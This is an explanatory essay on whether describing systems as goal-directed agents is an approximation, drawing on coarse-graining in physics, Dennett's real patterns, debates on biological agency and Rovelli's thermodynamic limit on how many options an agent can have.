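# Is Agency an Approximation? Where the Agent Description Fails, and How to Define Goal-Directed AI Agents

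## What an agent model is and what makes a description approximate

In artificial intelligence, economics and philosophy, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of a goal. Economists treat firms as agents, some biologists treat bacteria as agents, and computer scientists design programs to be agents. Each of these systems is also a very large number of particles obeying physical laws that do not refer to goals or choices. The agent description leaves out nearly all of that physics. Physicists, philosophers and AI researchers have therefore asked whether the description is only approximately true and, if so, where it stops working. Most of the vocabulary for answering these questions comes from physics, because physicists have long worked with descriptions that leave things out.

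### The parts of an agent model

An agent model describes a system as something that receives observations, chooses actions by a policy and pursues a goal. A household thermostat is a simple example. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) considers one that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heating as it is. The plastic casing is a natural agent boundary, which separates the agent from its environment. The observations are the temperature readings. The actions are turning the heat on, turning it off and doing nothing, and the policy is the rule that assigns one of these actions to each reading. The goal is to keep the room within a degree of the set temperature.

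John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, used stronger words. He ascribed to the thermostat three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He conceded that nobody needs such language to understand a thermostat, and that he defended it partly as a provocation. But it has the modest advantage of staying the same across thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. McCarthy also described a fault in his own house, where the upstairs was too hot. The agent description suggested two sensible things to check, whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there and whether the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither was the cause. A valve had stuck, in plumbing that the agent description omits.

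Researchers disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) argues that it isn't, because it only compares a temperature with a setpoint. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the term for systems more like a robot taxi, which uses a model of the city to compare routes before taking one.

One difficulty is deciding which pieces of a system count as the parts listed above. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, a set of prior choices about where the system's boundary runs, which variables count as causes, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. If the thermostat's boundary is drawn around the switch alone, the temperature sensor becomes part of the environment. Similarly, one can count a whole neural network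 as the agent, or only its last few layers. Anyone applying a formal test for agents has to make such choices before the test can give an answer.

A goal like the thermostat's sorts outcomes into good and bad. Many agent models need a finer scale, because actions have uncertain results and some results are better than others. The usual tool is expected utility, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

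EU(action) = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the idea with a walker deciding whether to bring an umbrella. Suppose staying dry with free hands is worth 10, staying dry while carrying an umbrella is worth 8, getting soaked is worth 0, and the chance of rain is 30%. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it gives 8 whatever the weather, so a walker who maximises expected utility takes it. If the chance of rain falls below 20%, the same walker leaves it behind. The utilities and the chance of rain are therefore enough to work out what the walker does under each forecast, without describing what happens in the walker's brain.

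### When a summary can stand on its own

Physicists call it coarse-graining when they describe a system by a few summary variables and discard the rest of its detail. The standard example is a gas. Four litres of air contain roughly 10²³ molecules. If we treat each molecule as a point, its position takes three numbers and its momentum another three, so the full physical state, or microstate, is a list of about 6 × 10²³ numbers. An engineer uses volume, pressure and temperature instead. A macrostate is the set of all microstates that share the same values of those three variables, and it contains an enormous number of them.

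It is hard to find a summary that discards detail but still allows predictions. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy* (Robertson, 2018) gives an example that fails to do this, in which the masses and positions of everyone in Cambridge are replaced with the population's centre of mass. This quantity is well defined, but to learn where it will be in an hour, one has to follow all the individuals and average again. Pressure and temperature do allow predictions. If a sealed, rigid vessel of air is warmed slowly from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure rises by about 10%, whichever microstate the gas was in. Such variables form a closed description, which means that one can predict their future from them alone, to a stated accuracy.

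The mathematics shows what this success depends on. Physicists represent what they know about the gas as a probability distribution over microstates, and split it into a part that they keep and a part that they discard. The exact equation for the kept part then contains two awkward terms. One depends on the discarded detail at the starting time, and the other depends on the whole past history of the kept part. Robertson sets out the conditions for getting rid of both. The discarded part must be zero at the start, and the influence of the past must fade within a time so short that the kept part hardly changes meanwhile. The equation then reduces to

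rate of change of the kept part ≈ D × (kept part now)

where D is a fixed operator and the discarded detail no longer appears.

These are conditions on the gas and on the choice of variables. Many textbooks instead justify coarse-graining by the limited precision of measuring instruments, and critics have replied that its results must then be an artefact of human eyesight. Robertson rejects this justification because some observable variables have no closed dynamics, and because nobody uses the resolution of a particular instrument to derive these equations. *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems* likewise recommends the smallest set of variables that typically follow a law of their own.

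Pressure and temperature can easily stop giving a closed description of a gas. When a partition is pulled out and the gas rushes into an empty chamber, for a moment it has no single pressure. A richer set of variables, namely the density, flow velocity and temperature at each point, restores a closed description, and fluid dynamics uses these. Even whether a gas has settled into equilibrium depends on the scales of time, energy and length that one chooses to examine (Maes, 2026, *What is Nonequilibrium?*).

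The agent model would be closed in the same sense if observations, policy and goal were enough to predict a system's actions without examining its circuitry or cells. According to McCarthy, someone who wants to know the result of a computer program can ignore the transistors, because the program's variables determine what happens next. But when people ascribe beliefs to a human being or goals to a society, the system they get is always highly incomplete, and its behaviour cannot be fully predicted from the higher-level facts and laws, even if the underlying physics is deterministic.

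Rovelli (2020) argues in *Agency in Physics* that agency appears exactly where some nearly closed description breaks down. A meteorite that hits the Moon is an agent, in a thin sense, within an account of the lunar surface that ignores where the meteorite came from. A person is an agent in a richer sense, because the visible state of the world does not determine what the person will do next. This view seems compatible with treating the agent description as an approximation. A description of the world in large-scale physical variables may have a gap wherever there is a person, and a description in terms of beliefs and goals may fill part of that gap.

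### How wrong, and under what conditions

An approximate description becomes useful once it comes with its regime of validity, the range of conditions in which it stays within a stated error. Take kinetic energy, the energy of motion. Newton's formula is ½mv². The relativistic formula, given in UCF's textbook chapter *Relativistic Energy*, is (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²), and it reduces to Newton's at low speeds. Newton's value is about 0.75% too low at a tenth of the speed of light and about 69% too low at nine tenths. Someone who can tolerate a 1% error can use Newton's formula up to about 11.5% of light speed, and a 10% tolerance extends that to about 36%. The regime therefore depends on both the physics and the tolerance the user picks. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, doubts that any single standard of allowable error suits every case, since a 10% error can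 be excellent in one context and egregious in another.

McCarthy built the same idea into his logic for mental terms. He pairs a detailed theory with an approximate one and includes a predicate that is true of exactly the states of the world where the approximate theory applies. Discussions of agency seldom include such a predicate or specify the agent model's error, and it is not obvious what units to use for that error. One could count wrongly predicted actions or measure how much utility an agent loses compared with an ideal chooser, but these measures may disagree.

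Errors do not always grow as smoothly as they do for kinetic energy. Air at room temperature and pressure has a mean free path, the average distance a molecule travels between collisions, of about 68 nanometres. In a vessel a centimetre across, molecules collide often enough for the equations of fluid flow to work very well. The equations stop being applicable as the mean free path approaches the size of the vessel. If less than a millionth of the original pressure remains, the molecules mostly fly from wall to wall without colliding. What happens at one point then depends on how molecules left a distant wall, and the local density, velocity and temperature no longer determine how they will change. A small correction cannot fix the fluid equations here, because they rely on frequent collisions.

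### Approximation and idealisation

A description can also be inexact because it is, strictly speaking, about something else. Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, uses "approximation" for an inexact description of the real system, and "idealisation" for a different system, real or imagined, some of whose properties inexactly describe the real one. He illustrates the difference with a body that falls from rest through thin air. Its speed is

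v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the drag. If k is small, the first term, gt, is nearly right early in the fall. Used as a rough statement about this body in this air, v = gt is an approximation. Imagine instead a second body that falls in a vacuum, for which v = gt is exactly true, and one has an idealisation.

An idealisation can always be turned into an approximation by keeping the formula and dropping the imagined system. The reverse step can fail. A bacterial colony grows roughly as n(0)e^(kt), and the fit improves as the colony gets larger, because the error from treating whole bacteria as a continuous quantity shrinks. But an infinitely large colony is not an idealisation of it, because the law would then reduce to infinity equals infinity. In other cases the limiting system exists but has the wrong properties. As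 a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction into an ever longer ellipsoid, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, about 2.36, but the infinite cylinder it becomes in the limit has a ratio of 2.

Decision theory includes many imagined agents, such as AIXI, a mathematically defined agent with unlimited computing power. Norton's examples are a reason to be careful with them, because even if real systems increasingly resemble such an agent in some respect, the unlimited agent might not share the properties of very capable limited ones.

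Robertson also draws a distinction that matters for agents, between leaving detail out and getting it wrong. Restoring the true details improves a description that distorts its object, but restoring omitted details may destroy what made a description useful. For example, putting the discarded molecular information back into the equations for a gas eliminates the closed equation. A statement that the thermostat switches the heat on below 19 degrees omits the wiring but may still be entirely true.

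### Three claims that often run together

Someone who calls agency "only an approximation" may mean that agents consist of parts that are not agents (the composition claim). Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as an information-processing system that models its environment with a view to later interactions. On this definition, an elementary particle cannot be an agent because it has no parts with which to build a model, although they think a system of four electrons could have enough structure. Even the exclusion of single particles depends on the level of description, since they allow in a footnote that an electron might qualify if its position and spin could serve as separate sets of variables.

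The speaker may instead mean that the agent model is never exactly right about any physical system (the inexactness claim), or that there are conditions in which the model fails altogether (the breakdown claim). Neither follows from the composition claim, as the Game of Life illustrates. In this grid world, invented by the mathematician John Conway, a fixed rule turns each cell on or off according to the state of its neighbours. A small pattern called the glider travels diagonally by one cell every four steps. No cell moves, so the glider is made entirely of things that do not travel. Yet on an otherwise empty grid, the statement that it travels at that speed is exact and remains so forever. If the glider runs into another pattern, it may be destroyed, and then there is no glider left to describe. So a description can be exact under some conditions and break down completely under others.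 Newton's formula for kinetic energy is the opposite case at everyday speeds, where it is always slightly wrong but the error is too small to matter.

The three claims need different evidence. Hardly anyone disputes the composition claim for thermostats or people, and it settles little by itself. The inexactness claim is easy to believe of ordinary devices, whose sensors drift and whose contacts wear out, but it is much harder to establish for every possible agent. The breakdown claim needs a specific condition and a reason why agency cannot survive it. Rovelli derives one such condition from a simple thermodynamic model, in which a system needs a temperature difference to choose between alternatives. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* gives another in its title.

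A claim that an AI system has a certain goal is part of an agent model and has the same limits as the model. Behaviour alone does not determine the goal. Abel and colleagues note that even a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, fits the description of a device whose goal is 20 degrees. They also cite the result that, when rewards are inferred from behaviour, a reward function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with anything a system does, since no action is then worse than any other. An observer needs some further principle to rule out such answers. The goal of a working thermostat is ambiguous in a subtler way. "Keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep the sensor at 20 degrees" predict the same behaviour in an ordinary room, but different behaviour when somebody holds a candle to the sensor. Developers who have watched an AI system only under test conditions are in a similar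 position, and more tests of the same kind will not show them which of two such goals fits the system elsewhere.

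## Whether agents are real if they are not fundamental

The composition claim, that agents consist of parts that are not agents, is often the beginning of a longer argument that ends with there being no agents at all. Its opening steps are easy to accept:

1. Fundamental physics describes the world in terms of particles, fields and the laws that they follow. Agents are not on the list.
2. Any agent there is consists of things on the list, arranged and moving in a particular way.
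3. "Agent" is therefore a word in a higher-level description of those things, and a complete account in the terms of fundamental physics could do without it.

None of this implies that agents are unreal. That would follow only if the things on the physicists' list were the only real things, which is a much stronger claim. In *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that someone who denies agency on these grounds might as well deny that hands exist, since a hand is only an arrangement of cells. They would also have to deny that ice melts, since melting is only the jostling of molecules overwhelming the bonds between them. A philosopher may be willing to accept all this, but agents would then be no less real than hands or melting ice.

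Another popular conclusion is that agents are merely in the eye of the beholder. This requires a different extra premise, that whatever belongs to a description is up to the person who gives it. People do choose their descriptions, but they don't choose how well those descriptions work. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares an object's centre of gravity with his own "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost. Both are exactly defined points, and neither is a particle or a field. Yet engineers use centres of gravity to predict whether things will topple, and nobody has a use for the sock centre. It takes evidence to find out which of the two agents resemble. (A separate objection is that a description needs a describer, who would seem to be an agent already.)

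### Three ways to predict what something will do

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that successful prediction was the evidence that agents are real. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The first, the physical stance, is to work out what the thing consists of and apply the laws of physics. The second, the design stance, is to assume that the thing will work as designed. Most people use the design stance to predict when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The method fails if someone fills the clock with liquid helium.

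To take the intentional stance towards a system is to treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those wants. By default, we assume it believes all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. We also start by assuming it is perfectly rational and revise downwards as necessary. On Dennett's view, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is a believer in the fullest sense.

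The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who were good enough at physics could predict everything we do from the motions of our particles. They would not need the intentional stance, so it seems that we are agents only to observers with limited minds. Dennett replies with the example of a stockbroker who orders 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians can predict exactly how the broker's fingers and vocal cords will move, but countless other movements, by this broker or somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't notice this have missed something true about the world. If they simulated all the alternatives one by one, the regularity would show up in their results, as one would expect if it is real.

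### A description shorter than a list

*Real Patterns* turns this idea into a test. Its example is a frame of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots followed by ten white ones, and so on. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, but stating the printing rule takes far fewer. If noise has changed some dots, one can state the rule and list the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

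Information theory shows how much noise a pattern can survive. If a fraction p of the dots are wrong, at random, the most economical list of exceptions takes about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

With 1% of the dots wrong, that is about 73 bits. With a quarter wrong, it is about 730 bits, which is still a modest saving. With half wrong, it is the full 900, and the rule saves nothing. Dennett treats the pattern as gone at that point, even though the same program printed the frame. Compression shrinks continuously to zero, so on this test patterns can fade gradually.

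Passing the test shows only that there is some pattern. To find out whether describing something in terms of beliefs and goals adds anything, we have to compare that description with other short descriptions of the same thing.

A film of a rock falling from a height of 20 metres yields a long list of positions, which the formula height = 20 − 4.9t² replaces with one line. The pattern is real, but saying that the rock wants to reach the ground doesn't shorten the record further, because it leaves out the timing. It also wrongly implies that a rock that landed on a shelf, a short roll from the edge, would roll off rather than stay there indefinitely. Dennett makes a related point about the lectern in his lecture room, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This description predicts only that the lectern will stay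 put, which everyone already knew, and the beliefs and wants were chosen to fit that fact.

A thermostat is a borderline case. A single rule can summarize a year's record of its temperatures and switchings, and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" roughly restates that rule. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for treating animals differently from thermostats, in which one mechanism explains every switching. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory input, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these cases and nothing else.

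Dennett accepts the thermostat as a minimal example and describes how to build it up. A simple thermostat's internal states are hardly about temperature, because the same device, connected differently, could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose we give it eyes that recognise shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. It would then be very hard to find anything else the device could be controlling. Its wiring would also be far more complicated, so describing it in terms of beliefs and goals would be a much greater simplification. The machine does not become an agent at any obvious point in this process.

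Dennett's clearest example is a chess program running inside the Game of Life, on a computer made from gliders and other patterns. It would occupy about 10¹³ cells, so a display with cells a millimetre across would be three kilometres wide. Predicting the program's next move from the Game of Life's rule means calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Someone who knows that the program is playing chess can look for White's best move instead.

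The agent description helps even when it doesn't single out one move. Suppose there are 36 legal moves, of which six are sensible. Recording which legal move the program made takes log₂ 36, or about 5.2 bits. If the program always makes a sensible move, log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, is enough. The agent description halves the record without including any information about individual cells, but it will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly or stray debris may drift in and break the machine.

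The observer still has to choose which pattern to use. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but has to calculate much more. Both can get rich from their bets. Similarly, two people may interpret a third person's beliefs differently, each predicting some actions that the other gets wrong, and neither may be able to improve by borrowing from the other. In such a case, Dennett thinks, no deeper fact settles which of them has found the person's real beliefs. Another philosopher, Donald Davidson, had likened rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, but these interpretations lead to conflicting predictions, which two temperature scales never do.

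So there may be more than one real pattern, and the choice between them may be a matter of convenience. But not every description picks out a real pattern. Astrologers also describe people using an elaborate system of patterns, but, as Dennett remarks, people get rich from those patterns only by selling them, not by using them to make predictions.

### Agency as failed prediction

*Agency is bugs and uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests nearly the reverse, that agency often reflects an observer's inability to explain and predict. Characters in a video game seem less like agents the better a player can predict them. A user may shout at a misbehaving program as if it were an enemy, while the programmer who wrote it looks for the bug. Humans would seem like automatons to a being that could predict them perfectly.

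Commenters on the post objected that many unpredictable things, such as coins, dice and the weather, don't seem like agents. The post had partly anticipated this by distinguishing randomness from Knightian uncertainty, in which one can't make a useful prediction, even a probabilistic one. This distinction rules out dice, because their odds are known. But it doesn't rule out a mysterious computer fault, which may well leave the user without useful odds and is still not an agent. One commenter suggested that people see agents in such cases because of an evolved bias, since it is safer to imagine an agent that isn't there than to overlook one that is.

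Another commenter had written a simulated robot that hunts for food particles. The commenter knew exactly how the robot worked and could predict its behavior, but was still willing to credit it with a limited sort of agency. Someone else suggested that even AlphaGo's programmers find the program intelligent while playing against it.

The post's author responded that agency is relative to the observer and there is no absolute difference between true and apparent agency. The disagreement with Dennett is sharpest here. In one of Dennett's examples, an eavesdropper hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone ask the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and say that the boss is coming to dinner. The eavesdropper predicts that within an hour a car will pull up and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian could make the same prediction by calculating the car's path through every intersection.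 If agency were a failure of prediction, the caller would seem less of an agent when the car arrived on time. For Dennett, the prediction succeeded because the eavesdropper treated the caller as an agent.

The two views overlap, since people mostly resort to the intentional stance when the physical stance is impractical. Ignorance of the physical details helps explain why they need another description, but not why this one works on people and chess programs and fails on dice. The post is more convincing as an account of when people feel they are dealing with an agent. Rovelli also ties agency to missing information, but he means information missing from the physical variables of a description, not an observer's bafflement.

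### Choosing when physics allows one future

An agent model includes several actions to choose from, but if the laws of physics are deterministic, the state of the world at one time allows only one future. The philosopher Helen Steward concludes that agency and determinism are incompatible, because an agent must be able to settle matters that were previously open. In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) accepts that agency requires open alternatives but denies that physical determinism excludes them.

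The argument has three steps. First, economists, psychologists and others who study human behaviour can't explain it without treating people as agents. Second, their explanations assume that people have alternatives, since they are meant to show, for example, why somebody voted for one party rather than another. Third, what is possible depends on the level of description, and the alternatives exist at the level of agents even if they don't at the level of particles.

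The same system can be deterministic at one level and indeterministic at another. Suppose that physical states 1 and 2 both count as "Anna is at the breakfast table, undecided". State 1 always leads to a state in which she drinks tea, and state 2 always leads to one in which she drinks coffee. Each physical state has exactly one future, but the coarser state, "undecided", has two. List considers it a mistake to regard only the finer description as correct.

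The mathematics is sound, but it also applies to a tossed coin. Even if the coin obeys Newton's laws exactly, the coarse state "spinning in the air" has two possible futures, heads and tails, yet nobody thinks the coin has options. When List criticises attempts to base free choice on quantum randomness, he argues that an agent needs forks it can choose among, and that the possible outcomes of a random process are not enough. By that standard, forks that result from coarse-graining are not enough either. The difference between Anna and the coin must come from the first step of the argument, that we can't explain her behaviour without beliefs and goals.

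The better an agent-level model predicts, the fewer alternatives it leaves open. The walker from earlier takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30%. If the model includes the walker's utilities and the forecast, and the walker maximises expected utility, only one action can follow. Yet the calculation still compares two actions, which suggests that an agent's options are the actions it evaluates, and that these can exist without any branching in its history. Real people's beliefs and desires may never fix their choices so tightly, but the remaining alternatives might then just reflect whatever the model leaves out. List's argument does seem to establish the more modest claim that deterministic physics alone doesn't prove that people have no options.

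### People who don't fit the model

Social scientists may need the agent model even though it sometimes misdescribes people. *Reducing Agents*, another LessWrong post, examines where it does. Evolution gave people a liking for certain tastes, and they act on it whether or not it helps them reproduce. If we modelled them instead as agents whose goal is to spread their genes, on the grounds that evolution shaped them, we would wrongly predict that they never eat a cookie unless they are starving.

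Saying instead that people want cookies doesn't work either, as the blogger Scott Alexander argues in a passage the post quotes. A dieter may feel a strong urge to eat the cookie on the table. But they would have no urge to press a button that teleported a cookie from the shop into their stomach, and would gladly press one that removed the craving. If somebody took the cookie away and the dieter forgot about it, they wouldn't later be upset at having eaten one fewer cookie. An agent with a stable preference for eating cookies would act differently in each of these situations.

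We can always add complications to the description of the dieter, such as a desire that grows as the cookie gets closer and a competing desire to stick to the diet. The post advises against this, and the compression test supports that advice, because each addition makes the description longer, and with enough of them it is no shorter than a list of what the dieter did. Dennett concedes that nobody is perfectly rational, and that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He compares interpreting them to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier. There may likewise be no fact about whether the dieter really wants the cookie.

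The agent description also fails for some machines. *Reducing Agents* describes a robot that fires a laser at anything blue. It looks like an agent whose goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world, until someone fits a colour-inverting lens and it starts firing at yellow things. A second robot plays the board game Connect 4, and its code explicitly represents it as a maximiser of expected utility. If an opponent briefly covers the top of the board, this robot still lets go of its piece and doesn't detect that it has failed to move.

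The post concludes that an agent model simpler than the robot's source code will always make a wrong prediction in some context. That may be so, but it is a very demanding standard, and the gas laws don't meet it either. The Connect 4 example is more interesting because it shows that describing a program as an agent that wants to win works only under certain conditions, such as an uncovered board, even when the program calculates expected utilities.

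### Whether biologists need the concept

Biologists and philosophers of biology have been having a similar argument about organisms. The biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek and the philosopher Denis Walsh hold that living things have agency. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), they define agency as a system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence and functioning by regulating itself in response to the conditions it meets. They believe agency can fill explanatory gaps left by research focused on genes.

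DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, reply that there is nothing left for agency to explain. Feedback mechanisms account for how organisms reach their apparent goals, and natural selection accounts for why organisms have those mechanisms. Their example is a healing wound. Saying that the body pursues the goal of healing doesn't help a biologist predict when healing will fail, as it does in some tumours, or decide what to alter in an experiment. An account of the signalling molecules that control clotting, inflammation and cell growth can help with both.

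DiFrisco and Gawne argue that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal for organisms either. Animals tend reliably towards death, from many starting points and despite disturbances, yet nobody wants to call death their goal. The bacterium *E. coli* switches to digesting lactose when glucose is scarce, but some heated fluids also switch between stable patterns of flow, and DiFrisco and Gawne say it isn't clear why the bacterium's switch should count as a decision and the fluid's should not. They would keep the word for humans and perhaps a few other species with complex nervous systems.

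Ball regards this as a category error. In his view, agency is something for biologists to explain through mechanisms, not an alternative to them. No one objects to the concept of photosynthesis on the grounds that light absorption and electron transfer already explain everything. Natural selection doesn't make further explanation unnecessary either, since it explains why foxes chase hares but not when a particular fox gives up or which way the hare turns. These depend on hunger, terrain, past experience and much else, and a theory of agency would describe how animals combine such factors into a decision.

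Ball concedes that some advocates have presented agency as an alternative to mechanistic explanation, and that it is fair to ask what criteria justify attributing to an organism a goal it never achieves. He adds that nobody can currently justify the claim that all organisms choose on the basis of desires.

His comparison with photosynthesis answers the objection that anything with a mechanism is not real in its own right. It doesn't show that agency is as useful a concept, because biologists can measure photosynthesis and agree on what it is. Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, proposes that a scientific account of agency must locate it among the causes of things and show that explanations need it. Ball acknowledges in his Quanta Magazine essay that there is no proper theory of agency yet. In the same essay, the philosopher Samir Okasha complains that "agency" is often just a fancier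 word for an organism's ability to vary its responses, which scientists have always recognised.

The answer may depend on the organism. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, observe that explanations in terms of goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones, though they risk leaving things out. Biologists already have a compact model of the genes involved in the bacterium's switch between sugars, and talk of decisions adds very little to it. No such model exists for the hare, so a prediction of where it will run should start from the assumption that it is trying to escape the fox.

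## Heat, entropy and the direction of action

Anything that acts needs usable energy, as a hare needs food to run from a fox. Some physicists have tried to turn this fact into an exact limit. If they are right, the breakdown claim holds under at least one condition, thermal equilibrium, where everything is at the same temperature and there is no net flow of heat. Rovelli, a physicist who works mainly on quantum gravity, makes the most explicit argument for this.

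### Where an account stops tracing causes

Rovelli starts from statements such as "if we compress a gas, it gets hotter". The "we" is an agent, perhaps a person pushing a piston. Wind can also compress air by driving it down a mountainside, and the gas gets hotter either way. An agent, in this broad sense, is a system whose physical causes a given account leaves out. The person and the wind are both agents here because the account of the gas doesn't include what makes them push.

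Rovelli distinguishes five kinds of agent by what the account assumes about those causes:

- An external agent is any system whose causes we simply don't look into, such as the meteorite that hits the Moon.
- An internal agent has complex workings that we could reconstruct, such as a computer that controls a door.
- A random agent follows laws that are genuinely probabilistic.
- An independent agent has workings too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a person deciding whether to open the door.
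- A supernatural agent would obey no physical laws, not even probabilistic ones. Rovelli sets this kind aside, because it would contradict what we know about the world.

Rovelli's formal description refers only to a gap in the macroscopic account, where one macroscopic history can continue in N different ways. It doesn't mention the observer's abilities, although the phrase "too complex for us" seems to make independent agency depend on them. Such a gap is compatible with determinism, as in the example of Anna's tea and coffee.

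### Why actions change the future

The N histories share a past and differ in their future. This is puzzling because the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. When one billiard ball hits another, we say that the collision changed the second ball's later velocity. But if we hold the later velocity fixed and imagine that the collision didn't happen, the ball's earlier velocity has to be different instead. Both descriptions fit the collision equally well. We hold the past fixed because we remember it and can't affect it, but this difference between past and future is what we need to explain.

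Rovelli's *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy* (2024) compare two ways of imagining that a stone never fell into a pond. If we hold the past fixed, the pond stays smooth. If we hold the future fixed, the ripples are still there, so they must have come from earlier ripples, and the energy that real ripples lose to the water as heat must have flowed back into wave motion. Mechanics allows this, but the second law of thermodynamics makes it extremely unlikely, because entropy, which measures how many microstates fit a system's macrostate, almost never decreases in an isolated system. So dissipation, the loss of ordered energy as heat, justifies saying that the stone affected the water afterwards and not before.

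The second law has a direction only because the universe began in a state of very low entropy, an assumption that philosophers of physics call the past hypothesis. Ismael (2023), in *Reflections on the asymmetry of causation*, uses this assumption to explain why we cannot affect the past. The laws of motion and ordinary statistics imply that a half-mixed cup of coffee and cream will soon be more mixed, but they also imply, absurdly, that it was probably more mixed a minute ago. If we add the past hypothesis, the likely history is that somebody poured in some cream. The same reasoning explains why footprints and scars on trees are reliable records. Together, the past hypothesis and the present macrostate fix every past event that left a macroscopic record, so nothing we do now changes the probability of those events. No such condition applies to the universe's final state, so our actions can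 still leave new records, such as footprints on a beach.

This asymmetry appears only in a macroscopic description, and Ismael considers whether it might be an artefact of how humans see the world, since a contrived grouping of the microstates could in principle make it run backwards. She replies by comparing agents to the turbines in a dam, which exist because there is a flow of water to exploit. Animals likewise evolved to exploit the thermodynamic gradient, and their senses respond to macroscopic variables because those variables carry usable records. A fox can infer from a hole in the ground that a rodent is probably nearby. Knowing the position of every molecule in the hole would hardly help unless the fox also knew about every outside influence on those molecules.

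This explanation of why the agents we know use the variables they do would be hard to improve on, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of agents. *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel, 2021) allows that different pockets of the universe might have opposite thermodynamic arrows. Agents in pockets with opposite arrows would then disagree about which events are causes and which are effects.

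### How many options a hot body can have

In Rovelli's simple model of an independent agent, the agent, A, is a body with temperature T_a and heat capacity C, which is the heat it loses in cooling by one degree. The world, W, has a lower temperature T_w and consists of N parts. A occasionally interacts with one of these parts at random. The average interval between interactions is much shorter than A's thermalisation time, which is roughly how long A takes to cool, but long enough for the parts of W to redistribute their energy evenly before the next interaction.

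Let r be the interval divided by A's thermalisation time. Rovelli assumes that A loses a fraction r of its temperature per interaction, so it passes on the heat

Q = C × r × T_a.

A's entropy falls by Q/T_a and the world's entropy rises by Q/T_w. The second amount is larger because W is colder. Writing ΔT for T_a − T_w, the total entropy increase is

ΔS = Q/T_w − Q/T_a = C × r × ΔT/T_w.

After the interaction, one part of W has more energy than the others. Before it, all N parts looked alike, and the macroscopic state gave no indication of which one would receive the heat. The outcome therefore supplies log₂ N bits of new information. Rovelli requires this to be less than the increase in entropy, which gives

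N < 2^(C × r × ΔT/T_w),

with C in units of Boltzmann's constant k, the constant that relates temperature to energy.

Suppose C is 1000k, about the heat capacity of 330 atoms in a solid, and r is 0.01. If A is hotter than W by a tenth of T_w, the exponent is 1000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. N must be less than 2, so A cannot choose between even two parts. If A is hotter than W by T_w, the exponent is 10, and N can be any number below 1024.

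Two details of the derivation need correcting. The formula treats bits as natural units of entropy, but one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69, natural units. Correcting this replaces the 2 in the formula with e, about 2.72. The assumption about cooling is also doubtful, because it implies that A loses heat on average even when A and W are at the same temperature. Under the usual law of cooling, the rate of heat loss is proportional to ΔT, so the heat transferred per interaction is C × r × ΔT and the entropy increase is C × r × (ΔT)²/(T_a × T_w).

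| Version of the bound | ΔT = 0.1 × T_w | ΔT = T_w |
|---|---|---|
| As Rovelli gives it | N < 2 | N < 1,024 |
| With the units corrected | N < 2.7 | N < 22,026 |
| With the units and the cooling law corrected | N < 1.1 | N < 148 |

With both corrections, A must be about 30% hotter than W to choose between two parts. The main conclusion still holds, because in every version the limit on the number of options falls to 1 as the temperature difference vanishes, which leaves A no choice. The limit falls smoothly, but A needs at least two options to choose, so it loses its last choice while it is still somewhat hotter than W.

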